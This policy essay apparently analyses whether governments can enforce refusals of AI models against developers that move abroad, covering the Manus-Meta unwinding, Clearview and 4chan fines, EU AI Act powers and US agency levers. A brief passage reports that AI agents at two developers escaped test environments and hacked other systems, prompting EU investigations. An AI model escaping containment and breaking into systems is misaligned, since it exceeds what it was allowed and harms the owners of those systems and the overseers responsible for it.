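In October, Butterfly Effect raised more than $500 million in a round led by the Chinese firms Boyu Capital and IDG Capital. According to AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026), an unnamed source said the company would not start the process of listing in Hong Kong before 2027. Its owners had considered turning it into a joint venture incorporated in China. Beijing had removed the American owner, but it is less clear whether the company's headquarters will also return to China.

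### Which levers worked

Manus had little left in China for Beijing to seize. According to the law firm Morgan Lewis in *The Manus Decision* (2026), the company had dismissed most of its local staff, and its original Chinese entity no longer existed. But the engineers had done the early work in China, and Morgan Lewis argues that the regulator claimed authority because of where the technology came from and how it left. This is the firm's inference, since the order gave no reasons. Trivium China's *China blocks Meta’s Manus acquisition using foreign investment security review* still listed jurisdiction as an open question after the order.

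Technology export law mattered less than expected. The commerce ministry raised it in January, but the final decision relied on the security review of foreign investment, which Geopolitechs' *NDRC's Manus Decision and China's CFIUS* compares to the American committee that examines foreign buyers. Under export law, officials would have had to identify a particular controlled technology and show that Manus had sent it abroad without a licence. A security review let them object to the whole sale. According to O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026), the order also targeted the Manus "project" rather than a named company, so reorganising subsidiaries would not have satisfied it.

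The formal penalties look weak against a company in California. CTILS's *The Compliance of the Meta-Manus Transaction* describes orders to restore the original situation, a bad mark in China's national credit records and possible joint action by several government departments, none of which would deter a buyer with no business in China.

The founders' presence in Beijing gave China more leverage. Xiao and Ji could not return to their homes and jobs in Singapore during the dispute, and they would have been running a Meta subsidiary from a country that had forbidden Meta to own it. Officials could keep them in China only because they had answered the summons. If they had stayed in Singapore, China would have needed Singapore's help, and Singapore said in July that the affair had not broken its laws, but that it respected other countries' security concerns. Refusing the summons would also have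 been risky, since the two men might never have been able to visit China safely again.

Meta had its own reasons to comply. Facebook is blocked in China, but Chinese exporters advertise heavily to Facebook users elsewhere, and Meta reported about $18 billion of revenue from China in 2024, roughly nine times what it had paid for Manus. No public evidence shows that Chinese officials threatened this business, and they may not have needed to. Once investors offered to refund the purchase price, Meta stood to lose far more from resisting than from giving up Manus.

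Beijing also had leverage over the buyers. Tencent is based in Shenzhen and needs Chinese regulators' permission to publish games and do much else. It is hard to know whether officials asked Tencent to join the buyback or it simply saw a good investment.

So the order worked because almost everyone who had to act on it had something to lose in China. It was less able to undo transfers that had already happened. BISI's *The Manus Case and Cross-border Tech Control* points out that returning money and shares is fairly simple, while removing Manus's technology from Meta's systems is harder. Meta's engineers also spent months working alongside the Manus team, and the order can't erase what they learned.

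### How far the case applies to a frontier developer

Manus did not train a frontier model. Its business runs largely on calls to other companies' language models, including Anthropic's Claude, according to Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies. Manus could move 40 engineers to Singapore and keep operating because it had no giant data center to leave behind. A frontier developer would take much longer to make the same move, so its government would have more time to respond.

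A frontier developer would also be much harder to buy back. Chinese investors could find $2 billion in four months, but Anthropic's November share sale valued the company at $1.5 trillion, or 750 times as much. Officials who wanted to stop a sale that large would have to act before it closed.

The dispute was about foreign ownership, not about whether Manus was safe to release. Beijing took no public action when the company moved its headquarters in mid-2025, but objected when an American company bought it. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account run by China's state broadcaster, insisted in its commentary *The prohibition of the Manus acquisition* that the order did not forbid AI companies to go abroad. The outbound investment rules suggest that officials would have legal grounds to act against a developer that moved to train a model Chinese regulators had refused, even if it did not sell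 itself to anyone. The Manus case does not show how hard they would try.

A democracy would find the exit bans hardest to copy, because the Manus founders faced no publicly known charges. But the order to undo a completed sale has American precedents. The Chinese company Kunlun bought control of the dating app Grindr in 2016. In 2019 the US committee on foreign investment told Kunlun to sell it, and Kunlun did so the following year. US officials could enforce the order without detaining anyone because Grindr's business was in California. If Grindr had moved to Singapore before the sale, as Manus did, the US would have had a much weaker claim.

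### Other Chinese companies

Companies with Chinese roots have been setting up in Singapore for years, with mixed success. TikTok set up an international headquarters there and still faced an American ban. The fashion company Shein became a Singaporean company while preparing to list in New York, but by April 2026 it had not listed anywhere, as Gordon notes.

HeyGen, which makes AI video software, had an easier time. It started in Shenzhen, moved to Los Angeles and closed its Chinese company, and its Chinese investors reportedly sold their shares to Americans. Beijing did not publicly object. HeyGen moved before DeepSeek's success in early 2025 made AI start-ups a matter of national pride, and no American technology giant bought it. It's hard to say which of these two facts protected it.

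MiroMind, a research laboratory that publishes models built partly on Alibaba's open Qwen models, has also left China. Chen Tianqiao, the billionaire founder of the Chinese games company Shanda, pays for it. Few founders could fund such a move themselves, but because Chen could, MiroMind did not need to sell itself to a foreign company, and Beijing had no acquisition to block. Beijing also had no easy way to summon him, because he has lived outside China for many years.

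Others have kept moving to Singapore since the Manus order, although the order made the choice harder. According to Gordon, Chinese founders who stay lose access to American funding and chips, while those who leave invite scrutiny when they try to list or sell their companies. Some may start abroad instead. A company with no Chinese predecessor gives regulators less to trace, though its founders will often still have relatives, property and citizenship in China.

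#### Pressure to bring companies home

Chinese regulators have since tried to close the route Manus took. New outbound investment rules took effect on 1 July 2026. According to Tolomia, the rules let officials block or reverse cross-border deals involving technology, talent or data of Chinese origin, wherever the company is incorporated. If that reading is right, even a company founded in Singapore by engineers from Beijing might need permission for some deals.

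China's securities regulator is also tightening control over "red chip" companies, as Withers' *First public blocking of foreign acquisition on economic security ground* (2026) explains. These companies operate mainly in China under a parent company registered abroad. Investors like this arrangement because they can sell their shares under familiar foreign law. If the regulator makes it harder for these companies to list, founders who want to raise money from the public have a reason to bring the parent company back to China, where officials have more direct control over it.

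Officials have also tried to influence private funding. According to Gordon, Bloomberg reported in April that Beijing was considering requiring AI companies to seek approval before taking American investment, and that the developers Moonshot AI and ByteDance had received warnings. This matters more for state leverage than the Manus order because both companies train their own large models.

#### China's draft controls on AI exports

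China already restricts some AI exports. In August 2020, when President Trump was trying to force a sale of TikTok's American business, the Chinese government added recommendation algorithms to its list of restricted technologies, so TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, needed a licence to transfer its algorithm to an American buyer.

On 16 October 2026, China proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft would cover the deployment of restricted models abroad, but not foreign customers' access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The draft would exempt technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain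 freely exportable.

Under these rules, a Chinese developer could earn money from customers in Singapore while keeping the restricted model on servers in China. It would need a licence to copy the weights to a data center in Singapore, and Beijing could refuse. The United States gave up the same standing power a month later, when it dropped the Diffusion Rule.

Until the draft is final, companies have to register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), so officials should at least know about them. The exemption for public technology limits what the controls can achieve. DeepSeek and Alibaba have published the weights of many of their models, and a team in Singapore can download those and keep training them without Chinese government approval. The controls would mainly affect models that developers decide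 not to publish.

### Britain's offer to Anthropic

Britain tried to attract Anthropic, an American developer, without asking it to leave the United States. In April 2026, after the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, the *Financial Times* reported that British officials had drawn up proposals for the company. They ranged from a larger London office to a dual listing, in which Anthropic's shares would trade in London as well as New York. One person familiar with the plans called the dual listing unlikely.

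Anthropic did expand in London, announcing that same month that it would take an office for about 800 people, roughly four times its staff there at the time. It had employed people in London since 2023 and had commercial reasons to grow, so the government's efforts to attract it may have made little difference. When Anthropic went public in November, it listed on Nasdaq.

Anthropic accepted the easiest part of Britain's offer, the London office. A second listing would have brought more disclosure rules and lawyers' fees, and probably little extra money, because British investors can already buy shares on Nasdaq. It also would not have moved the company's managers, computing or legal seat. The office does put staff in London, and they can stay there if relations between Anthropic and Washington get worse.

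Computing capacity has been slower to follow. In the same month, OpenAI paused Stargate UK, its planned British data center project, citing energy costs and regulation. A developer with hundreds of researchers in London but no large training site nearby still depends on machines in Indiana or Texas.

### Moving by degrees

Leicht had warned British and other officials against a public offer a month before the *Financial Times* story. He argued that an invitation would give Anthropic no bargaining power with Washington because the company could not really leave. If the story drew enough attention, he argued, Anthropic would have to reject the invitation loudly to avoid looking disloyal. He wanted allied governments to approach developers quietly and ask what it would take for them to do much more of their work abroad.

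Leicht's list of incentives includes long government contracts, investment from pension and sovereign wealth funds, lower corporate taxes and fast permits for data centers with their own power supply. He also wants host countries to let developers train on copyrighted and personal data at least as freely as they can in the United States. British law, for example, lets people copy works for text and data mining without permission only if the research is non-commercial. If a host country's rules are stricter than those in the United States, a developer might open large offices and data centers there but keep its most important work at home.

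A developer that moves slowly avoids most of the problems that would ruin a sudden move. It can hire in London as American staff leave, and rent or build data centers in Norway when it needs more computing power anyway. The long wait for new data centers does little harm as long as its American sites keep running, and it owes no inversion tax because it stays incorporated in Delaware.

Woodruff, who wrote the Redwood Research essay on whether American developers can leave, expects a gradual move to provoke a government response too. Officials can count chips and staff, and a developer worth a trillion dollars cannot build a gigawatt of data centers abroad in secret. Export licences also regularly give officials a chance to ask what the chips are for. Leicht largely agrees, predicting that the administration would react "restrictively and punitively in a heartbeat" if it thought allies were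 taking its AI companies away. He would present the expansion as allies buying American technology, discuss it closely with Washington and let the US government set some limits on what could move.

That concession makes the plan more realistic but much less useful to a developer that wants to escape a refusal. If the United States helps decide which models, chips and staff go abroad, it will probably keep back whatever it would most want to control later. Britain's experience is weak evidence either way. The US government does not seem to have objected to Anthropic's 800-person London office, but the parent company is still in California, so Anthropic has not really left.

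Manus also moved in stages. It had a Singapore company by 2023, moved its engineers in 2025 and sold itself to Meta that December. Beijing stepped in publicly only after the sale. A government can let the early stages pass and still stop a later one it cares about more. A developer following Leicht's advice might never reach such a stage, since it would stay American and do more of its work elsewhere. But it would still be subject to American orders everywhere it worked. Another order like the one in June would cut off a British researcher in Anthropic's London office as quickly as a foreign customer.

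## What can a country do if the developer is based elsewhere?

Britain has developers' offices on its territory, but most countries have no frontier developer, no large research office and few AI data centers. If Denmark refused an American company's model and the company blocked Danish users, Danish officials could act only against whatever the company still had in Denmark, unless another country's courts agreed to help.

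European regulators have been in this position for years with Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company.

### The fines against Clearview AI

Clearview, based in New York, copies photographs of faces from the public internet and sells searches of them, mainly to police forces. The Austrian privacy group noyb reports that the company claims to hold more than 60 billion photos. In 2024, Clearview said on its website that it did not offer its technology in the EU, the UK, Australia or Canada, according to JURIST's *Netherlands data protection authority fines US AI company 30.5M euros* (2024). In that respect it resembles a developer that has given up a market, although it still uses Europeans' faces.

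The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers foreign companies that monitor the behaviour of people in the EU, even if they sell nothing there. Regulators in four countries have fined Clearview under it:

| Country | Year | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | 2022 | €20 million |
| Greece | 2022 | €20 million |
| France | 2022 | €20 million |
| France, for ignoring its first order | 2023 | €5.2 million |
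| Netherlands | 2024 | €30.5 million |

The fines total €95.7 million, and Clearview does not appear to have paid any of it. The French and Greek regulators tried to make it pay and failed, according to Computable's *AP toont tanden in acties tegen Uber en Clearview* (2024). Clearview did not object to the Dutch decision in time and so lost its right to appeal. Its chief legal officer called the decision "unenforceable", according to Claims Journal's *Clearview AI Fined $33.7M by Dutch Data Protection Watchdog* (2024).

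Each unpaid fine made the next one easier to justify. The Dutch regulator treated Clearview's persistence after earlier sanctions as a sign of intent, according to the Library of Congress' *Netherlands* (2024). Clearview had also never appointed the EU representative that the GDPR requires, so the authorities had nobody in the EU to deal with. The EDPB, the EU's board of data protection regulators, lists that failure as a further violation.

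#### The British ruling on jurisdiction

Clearview fought the case only in Britain. The Information Commissioner fined it £7.5 million in May 2022 and issued an enforcement notice. The following year, a tribunal held that the Commissioner had no jurisdiction. According to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025), the Upper Tribunal largely reversed this in October 2025. It found that Clearview's work related to monitoring the behaviour of UK residents, and that selling to foreign police forces did not put a private company outside British law.

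The Court of Appeal heard Clearview's challenge from 19 to 21 October 2026. The judges have to decide whether Clearview itself monitors people, whether its work relates to monitoring by its customers, and whether serving foreign states exempts it (Rijo, 2026, *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*). No judgment appears to have followed by early December, and four and a half years after the fine, no tribunal has decided whether Clearview deserved it.

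If the Commissioner wins, he will still have to collect from a company with no known assets in Britain. Clearview evidently thinks the case is worth fighting anyway. It argues that an order to delete data could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*).

The Clearview ruling would be of limited help to a country that had refused an AI model. British law covered Clearview because the company was still handling British residents' images. A developer that had blocked British users and was training a model in Texas that Britain had refused might have no such link to Britain, unless its training data raised a similar privacy claim.

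#### Going after the directors

In September 2024, the chair of the Dutch regulator, Aleid Wolfsen, said his office would investigate whether it could fine Clearview's directors personally. The investigation doesn't seem to have produced a result. A director in New York can ignore a Dutch fine about as easily as the company can. Wolfsen also warned Dutch organisations that using Clearview was illegal and that they could be fined, which was an easier threat to carry out because they were in the Netherlands.

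Austrian law also allows criminal prosecution, which is harsher. Austria's data protection authority had found Clearview's processing unlawful in one person's case but ordered only deletion and the appointment of a representative, according to IAPP's *Austria's DPA rules on Clearview AI's data processing*. In October 2025, noyb filed a criminal complaint against the company and its managers under section 63 of the Austrian data protection act, which carries up to a year in prison. That is just long enough for a European arrest warrant, so a charge or conviction could make travel anywhere in the EU risky for the managers, as it was for Telegram's founder. Austrian prosecutors do not appear to have announced any step since.

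### Why courts do not collect foreign fines

An American court will usually enforce a British judgment over an unpaid invoice but will normally refuse to collect a British fine. Chief Justice John Marshall wrote in 1825 that no country's courts enforce another's penal laws, and British courts follow much the same rule.

American judges decide whether a payment is penal by looking at its purpose. In *Huntington v. Attrill* (1892), the Supreme Court asked whether a law punishes a wrong against the public or compensates an injured person. A GDPR fine goes to the state and punishes the company, so it counts as penal. Most US states have also passed laws on foreign money judgments, and these laws exclude fines and penalties.

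The reasoning follows from the limits on enforcement jurisdiction. If a court in New York seized Clearview's money to pay a French fine, it would be carrying out French public policy in the United States. It would also have to choose which foreign policies to enforce, and judges prefer to leave that choice to governments. Governments can agree on exceptions by treaty or common legislation. EU members, for example, collect some of one another's fines, but they have no such arrangement with the United States for fines under the GDPR or the AI Act.

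Compensation is easier to enforce abroad. A country could let people harmed by a model sue the developer, then ask an American court to enforce the award. The American judge would still check whether the foreign court had jurisdiction and whether the award violated the US Constitution. And if a refused model is still in training, it may not have harmed anyone yet.

Americans who sued Clearview in their own courts did much better than the European regulators. In March 2025, a federal judge in Chicago approved a settlement that gave people in the database a 23% stake in the company. The stake was then worth roughly $50 million.

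### Ofcom and 4chan

Britain's Ofcom ran into the same limit with 4chan, an anonymous American message board. 4chan is registered in Delaware and has no UK establishment, according to Burges Salmon's *4chan challenges Ofcom's jurisdiction under the UK's Online Safety Act*. Ofcom fined it £20,000 plus daily penalties in October 2025 for failing to answer questions, and £520,000 in March 2026, mostly for having no age checks. According to Scottish Legal News' *And finally… spin your wheels*, 4chan's lawyer replied with an AI-generated picture of a hamster when Ofcom renewed its demand for the larger sum.

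4chan and another forum, Kiwi Farms, had already sued Ofcom in Washington to stop it from applying the Online Safety Act to them. On 15 September 2026, Judge Rudolph Contreras dismissed the case because Ofcom, as part of the British state, is immune from most lawsuits in American courts. According to *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act* (Curcio, 2026), he wrote that the forums were using American courts to attack when they could use them only to defend themselves.

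The shield may be all that 4chan needs. *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case* (Byrne, 2026) quotes the judge as adding that American courts generally refuse to enforce foreign judgments that violate the Constitution and need not enforce penal ones. Byrne, who is 4chan's lawyer, declares victory based on these remarks, which do not bind later courts. But the remarks follow the established rule, and Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, told Parliament in October that Ofcom might be unable to recover some fines because of foreign courts.

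By then, companies had paid only two of the 11 fines Ofcom had issued under the act since March 2025. Four of the sites that had not paid had blocked British users and three had changed nothing, according to a report quoted in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case* (Tsai, 2026). Blocking British users solves much of the problem for Ofcom, because British children can no longer easily reach the site. A government that refused a model because it might help someone build a weapon would gain much less, since the danger could come from a user in any country.

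Companies also obey more often than the unpaid fines suggest. Byrne says about 200 American platforms received Ofcom's orders and only four, all his clients, refused. A pornography provider put age checks in place as Ofcom (2026) fined it £730,000. Meta, X and TikTok challenged Ofcom's demands for data in court and lost, according to Law360's *Meta, X, TikTok Lose Fight Over Ofcom Data Demands*. These companies have offices in Britain and sell advertising there, so they have more to lose than 4chan by ignoring the regulator.

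#### American laws against foreign orders

In 2010, Congress barred American courts from enforcing foreign libel judgments that fall short of US free speech standards. Two bills now before Congress, the GRANITE Act and the HOMEFRONT Act, would go further by removing foreign regulators' immunity and letting Americans sue them over censorship orders. Under either bill, the 4chan lawsuit would probably have survived Ofcom's main defense.

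Like the AI bills, both will lapse in January unless Congress passes them first. They also target online speech, so an AI developer would have to argue that an order to withdraw a model is censorship. The developer might find sympathetic politicians. Smith (2026), in *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?*, notes that American politicians already see British and EU online safety laws as overreach.

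### What other countries hold over today's developers

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are far more exposed to pressure from foreign governments than Clearview or 4chan, because they have offices and customers in dozens of countries.

#### Subsidiaries and bank accounts

OpenAI and Anthropic both serve European customers through Irish companies. Irish courts can freeze those companies' accounts, and courts elsewhere in the EU can order a local customer to pay the state what it owes them. In September 2026, Ireland's data protection regulator fined Google €403 million and gave it six months to change how it handles location data (Stanciuc, 2026, *Ireland's data watchdog has fined Google €403M over location data*). Google can appeal, but because its European headquarters and thousands of its staff are in Dublin, it can't ignore the order the way Clearview would.

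A state can quickly use up this leverage. Russian bailiffs seized the bank account of Google's Russian subsidiary in 2022. The subsidiary filed for bankruptcy, and Google kept operating everywhere else.

Brazil did better against the social network X in 2024. X closed its Brazilian office to avoid complying with a judge's orders, so the judge blocked the site and took money from the accounts of Starlink, a satellite internet company also controlled by Elon Musk. X paid about $5 million in fines and returned within six weeks of the block. X wanted its large Brazilian audience back, and Starlink did not want to lose its customers there. A developer that had given up on Brazil and had no sister company there could have stayed away.

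#### Research offices

Google DeepMind in London is the strongest case. Press reports in 2025 put its British staff at about 2,000, out of roughly 6,000 worldwide, and its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, works in Britain. Britain could pass a law forbidding them to work on a refused model, and its courts could enforce that law against both the staff and the British company.

Ministers can also block transfers of sensitive technology to foreign owners under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, even between companies in the same group. They first blocked a deal under the act in 2022, when they stopped the University of Manchester from licensing a vision-sensing technology to a Chinese company. The power would be less useful for technology that Google already holds in California. Google's American researchers could continue work on the refused model using American chips, though more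 slowly and without some of the people who knew it best.

Other offices are smaller. Anthropic's new London office, for example, is meant for about 800 people. OpenAI said in February that London would become its largest research centre outside the United States. Both companies also have offices in cities such as Dublin, Munich and Tokyo, but many of those staff work on sales and support, so losing them would hurt revenue more than research.

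#### Data centers and suppliers

A state can shut down a data center on its territory, but few states have one that a frontier developer couldn't replace. Even the large Malaysian site at Johor Bahru has well under half the capacity of Colossus 2 in Memphis. Britain's Isambard-AI belongs to a public research programme, so shutting it down would not affect any American developer.

Some countries have suppliers that developers depend on indirectly. Besides the Dutch and Taiwanese chokepoints in chip making, Britain has Arm, whose processor designs Nvidia, Amazon and Google use. Germany's Siemens Energy and Japan's Mitsubishi Heavy Industries are two of the three main makers of large gas turbines, which power many new data centers. These companies sell to chip designers and power companies, so a government that cut off supply to stop one model would also hurt its own country's exporters and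 the developer's competitors.

### Can a country gain leverage by hosting?

Leicht wants smaller countries to attract American developers' data centers, and one of his main reasons is leverage. A country that can switch off computing the developer needs can make a credible threat, and other governments will find it harder to cut that country off. He compares such countries to oil exporters, some of which have gained influence with single-digit shares of world supply. He argues that if a group of countries could take 10% of the world's inference compute (the computing that answers users' requests) offline, its price would rise everywhere.

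Hosting a developer's data centers could also make contracts with it more reliable. Suppose Canada signs a deal for access to a developer's best models, and the US government later tells the developer to break it. Canada could respond by closing the developer's Canadian data center. Leicht thinks developers would accept this risk because any country, including the United States, might close the data centers it hosts, and a developer with computing in several countries can't have all of it shut down by one government.

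Brookings sees the same leverage as a danger to the United States that would be hard to undo because data centers are so expensive to move.

Countries other than the United States and China have about 18% of AI compute between them, and none is close to the 10% on its own. A coalition would need more than half of that 18%, including sites in countries as different as Malaysia, the UAE and Norway. Its members would also have to act together, and any member that kept its data centers running would profit from the higher price of compute.

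The threat would also fade faster than an oil embargo. If the world's stock of AI computing grew 2.5-fold a year, in line with recent chip sales, the time needed to replace a lost tenth would be

ln(1/0.9) ÷ ln(2.5) = 0.115 years, or about six weeks.

Supply would still be a tenth lower than otherwise, so prices would stay somewhat higher. But a developer could avoid the shortage by outbidding smaller customers. It could also prepare by keeping copies of its weights elsewhere and by renting its foreign sites rather than owning them, so that the landlord would bear much of the loss. The host country would lose rent, tax and probably the next investor, so it could carry out this threat only once.

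Closing a site would interrupt work on a refused model only if the developer was training the model there. If the developer just used the site to answer users' questions, it could send those questions to servers elsewhere.

#### Retaliation by the home state

The United States has repeatedly sided with its technology companies. In June 2025, President Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its tax on large digital companies, and Canada dropped the tax two days later. In July, the US Treasury sanctioned the Brazilian judge who had blocked X, though his handling of the prosecution of former president Jair Bolsonaro was also a reason. It lifted the sanctions that December.

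The EU has faced similar pressure. After the European Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, the State Department barred a former commissioner, Thierry Breton, from entering the United States. The US trade representative threatened restrictions on European service companies and named the French AI developer Mistral as a possible target. The US government has since joined Musk's attempt to overturn the fine, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*.

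The US government could also withhold AI models, as it did with two from Anthropic in June 2026. A country that closed an American developer's data center might lose access to the developer's other models and to new chips. The US government might not retaliate if it also had doubts about the model that country was refusing, and it could even find the refusal useful. A smaller country's best chance of stopping a model may be to persuade the developer's home state to refuse it as well.

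### What the European Commission could enforce

Reuters, citing a Bloomberg report of 4 December, said the European Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as December 2026. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. In October, *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (The Next Web) said the Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models.

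Besides restricting a model's access to the EU market, the Commission can use the AI Act to demand documents, evaluate the model and require the developer to reduce the model's risks. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its annual revenue. For Anthropic, that would be about $977 million if revenue in the second half of 2026 only matched the $16.28 billion of the first. Member states' courts must enforce these fines without reconsidering whether they are justified.

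If Anthropic or OpenAI then left the EU, the Commission's powers would weaken to different degrees:

| Order | While the company operates in the EU | After it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Hand over documents or give access to the model | Enforceable through fines | Refusal risks only another fine |
| Withdraw the model from the EU | Enforceable against the company and its local partners | Mostly unnecessary; local partners can close remaining routes |
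| Pay a fine | Collectable from accounts, property and customers' payments | Collectable only from what the company left behind |
| Stop training in the United States | No clear power | No practical means |

The order to withdraw a model is the easiest to enforce because developers have local partners. Amazon and Microsoft resell developers' models to European customers from data centers in the EU, and both would probably stay if Anthropic or OpenAI left. Regulators can also act through app stores. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* that the Commission is already asking Google, Apple and Meta how newly banned apps that create fake nude images reach users through their platforms.

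To collect a fine, the Commission would have to act before the company had left. An orderly departure could take months, because the company would have to dismiss staff, end leases and bill customers, and a court might freeze its assets in the meantime. Once customers had paid their last invoices, there would be little left to seize. An American court would probably treat the fine as penal, like those against Clearview, and refuse to enforce it. The debt would still matter if the company wanted to return.

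The conduct under investigation may be the hardest part to control. The AI Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and The Next Web reported that some lawyers think the exemption covers the escaped agents. If they are right, the Commission might be unable to order safer testing even though both companies have offices in Dublin. Prosecutors could use national computer crime laws if any of the hacked systems were in the EU, but those laws generally require intent, so prosecutors would have to show that someone at the company meant the agents to break in.

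## Would a government use these powers, and would courts allow it?

The European Commission has no practical way to stop a model from training in the United States, so a refusal that covers training would require the US government to act. US officials could withhold chips from a developer, freeze its money or restrict where its weights go. But the leading developers are worth a trillion dollars or more and can afford to fight in court. Officials have also hardly tried to use these powers, apart from the 18-day order against two Anthropic models in June.

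### The argument that no developer could leave

Woodruff's essay for Redwood Research concludes that American frontier developers will probably stay in the country even if they badly want to go. It is about any departure, not just one that follows a safety refusal. A developer might also leave because it feared political retaliation or the decline of American democracy, and Woodruff expects the government to block it in any of these cases. His argument has four premises:

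1. To get free of US control, a developer has to move its chips, staff, money and intellectual property. If it leaves one of them behind, it either remains subject to US orders or falls behind its competitors.
2. The president can block most of these moves without Congress, using export controls and the emergency powers in IEEPA.
3. The developer could not move secretly, because it would have to coordinate hundreds or thousands of staff and ship millions of chips.
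4. Officials, Congress and the public would want the president to stop it.

Woodruff allows one exception to the claim that a developer needs everything at once. A company already far ahead of everyone else could abandon its American property and start again abroad. Few developers will ever be that far ahead, but a regulator may be most inclined to refuse a model much more capable than its rivals, and the owner of such a model might manage with a smaller cluster abroad.

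The claim about presidential power is strong for chips and money and weaker for model weights, which a developer can still generally copy abroad without a licence. Woodruff also argues that it is much easier to keep a developer in the country than to nationalise it. In 1952, the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress, even during the Korean War. A president who blocks exports and payments, however, is using authority Congress has already granted.

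Woodruff is surely right that a whole company could not leave unnoticed, though a few engineers could copy a file of weights overnight.

Woodruff expects officials to react to a frontier developer's departure as they would if Lockheed Martin, the weapons maker, announced a move to Canada. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called American dominance in AI a "national security imperative", and the government has bought a 10% stake in the chipmaker Intel. He doesn't think moving to an allied country would protect the developer. The United States has made foreign banks disclose Americans' accounts, and it used sanctions to make European companies follow its policy on Iran. It could limit the diplomatic damage by prosecuting only the developer's leaders and cutting off particular American services.

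All of this suggests that officials would want to keep the developer, but it is less evidence about whether they would uphold a refusal. A president who cares mainly about America's lead in AI could keep an unhappy developer by blocking its exit or by withdrawing the refusal that made it want to leave. Withdrawing the refusal would be quicker and would not frighten investors.

For the same reason, a threat to leave may still have some value. Woodruff thinks the threat no longer gives developers bargaining power, because the government knows it can stop them. But officials may prefer to avoid the confrontation, and the federal powers he describes do not stop a company from moving between American states. In August 2024, OpenAI warned that SB 1047 could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. The governor vetoed the bill the next month, although he gave other reasons.

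### Which objections hold up

One objection is that Washington has been letting more advanced chips go abroad, even to China, so it may be less protective than Woodruff assumes. Woodruff replies that chip sales leave the profits, jobs and tax revenue with American companies and make other countries more dependent on American technology. Officials can also stop the sales later, but they would struggle to bring back a company that had left. The July rule for the UAE supports this view, because it gives American developers easier access to chips there as long as they keep their headquarters in the United States.

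A developer could move to Paris and keep renting data centers in Virginia. That is probably legal today, but the developer's cloud provider would still have to obey US orders. Leicht expects that the Trump administration could quickly restrict a newly foreign company's access to American computing, even if the company rented through a US subsidiary. The November rule on Chinese customers shows how the Commerce Department might write such a restriction.

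Staff can leave freely, as the objection says. Woodruff accepts that export and financial controls would not stop individuals from going abroad with their own savings, but doubts that they could compete using only what they remember. Mistral's record fits this view so far. Anthropic's founders did catch up with OpenAI, but they stayed in San Francisco.

The objection about hardware is the hardest to answer. Developers replace AI chips every few years, so the location of today's chips will soon matter less than where the next ones go. A developer could send its new chips to Norway and let its American sites age, without shipping any old chips out of the country. The Biden-era Diffusion Rule would have made some large American companies keep at least half of their AI computing at home, but no such minimum applies now. US export controls still cover the new chips, so the government could stop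 this, but it would have to decide before most of the computing was abroad that a series of ordinary shipments amounted to a departure.

### Who would have to act after a refusal

A safety regulator would control few of these powers itself. The others belong to offices with their own legal conditions and priorities:

| Office | What it could do | What it would need |
|---|---|---|
| Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), in the Commerce Department | Restrict exports of chips or of the model | A national security or foreign policy reason |
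| Treasury | Freeze the developer's money | A presidential emergency and a foreign interest in the property |
| Justice Department | Prosecute executives or ask a court to stop the training | A law that the developer is breaking |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Investigate what the developer told investors | Evidence that it misled them |
| Attorneys general of Delaware and California | Sue over the company's charter or a charity's duties | Their own decision to act, since Washington cannot order them to |

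Suppose Congress passes the MONITOR Act and the new regulator in the Commerce Department refuses a San Francisco developer's model. The regulator and BIS would both answer to the Commerce Secretary, so BIS could restrict exports of the model's weights the same day if the secretary agreed. A regulator in Homeland Security, or in the separate AI department that Senator Sanders proposes, would first have to persuade the head of another department.

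If the developer set up a company in Singapore, BIS would need a majority vote of several departments, including State, Defense and Energy, to put that company on the Entity List. To stop a training run in Texas, the regulator would probably have to ask the Justice Department to go to court, because most federal agencies cannot bring their own lawsuits. If any one of these offices hesitated, the developer would gain time.

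#### Lobbying

Others would lobby alongside the developer. If the government stopped Anthropic from training, cloud companies would lose a great deal of promised revenue, and Anthropic's investors would also complain.

Nvidia has shown that a company can get an export restriction reversed. In April 2025, BIS restricted exports of its H20 chip to China. In July, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met President Trump, and within days the company said the government had promised to grant the licences. If Nvidia could do this in three months, a developer backed by Amazon, Google and Nvidia might get a refusal reversed at least as fast.

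#### Rivalry with China

Some security officials would argue that holding back the best American model helps Chinese developers catch up, but they would also worry about Chinese spies stealing the weights from a foreign data center. They might therefore oppose an order to stop the model's training and strongly support one to keep it in the country.

The Pentagon is also a customer. If it expected to use the refused model for cyber defence or intelligence, it would have its own reason to want the refusal lifted.

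#### What a president can change

A president who supports the refusal can get federal agencies to move quickly. On 27 February 2026, Trump told every agency to stop using Anthropic's products. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how agencies responded. The government's purchasing agency suspended the models that day, and the next day the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused a request to use Claude. The Treasury had removed Anthropic's models by the end of the following week, and the SEC told its staff to remove Claude too.

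These agencies were only giving up a product. The Treasury did not freeze Anthropic's money, and the SEC did not stop it from raising more. Using those powers would have required legal grounds as well as an instruction from the White House.

China also divides these powers among agencies, but a company has less chance to exploit the gaps between them. Its foreign investment law makes security review decisions final, so Meta had no ordinary court appeal over Manus.

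### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

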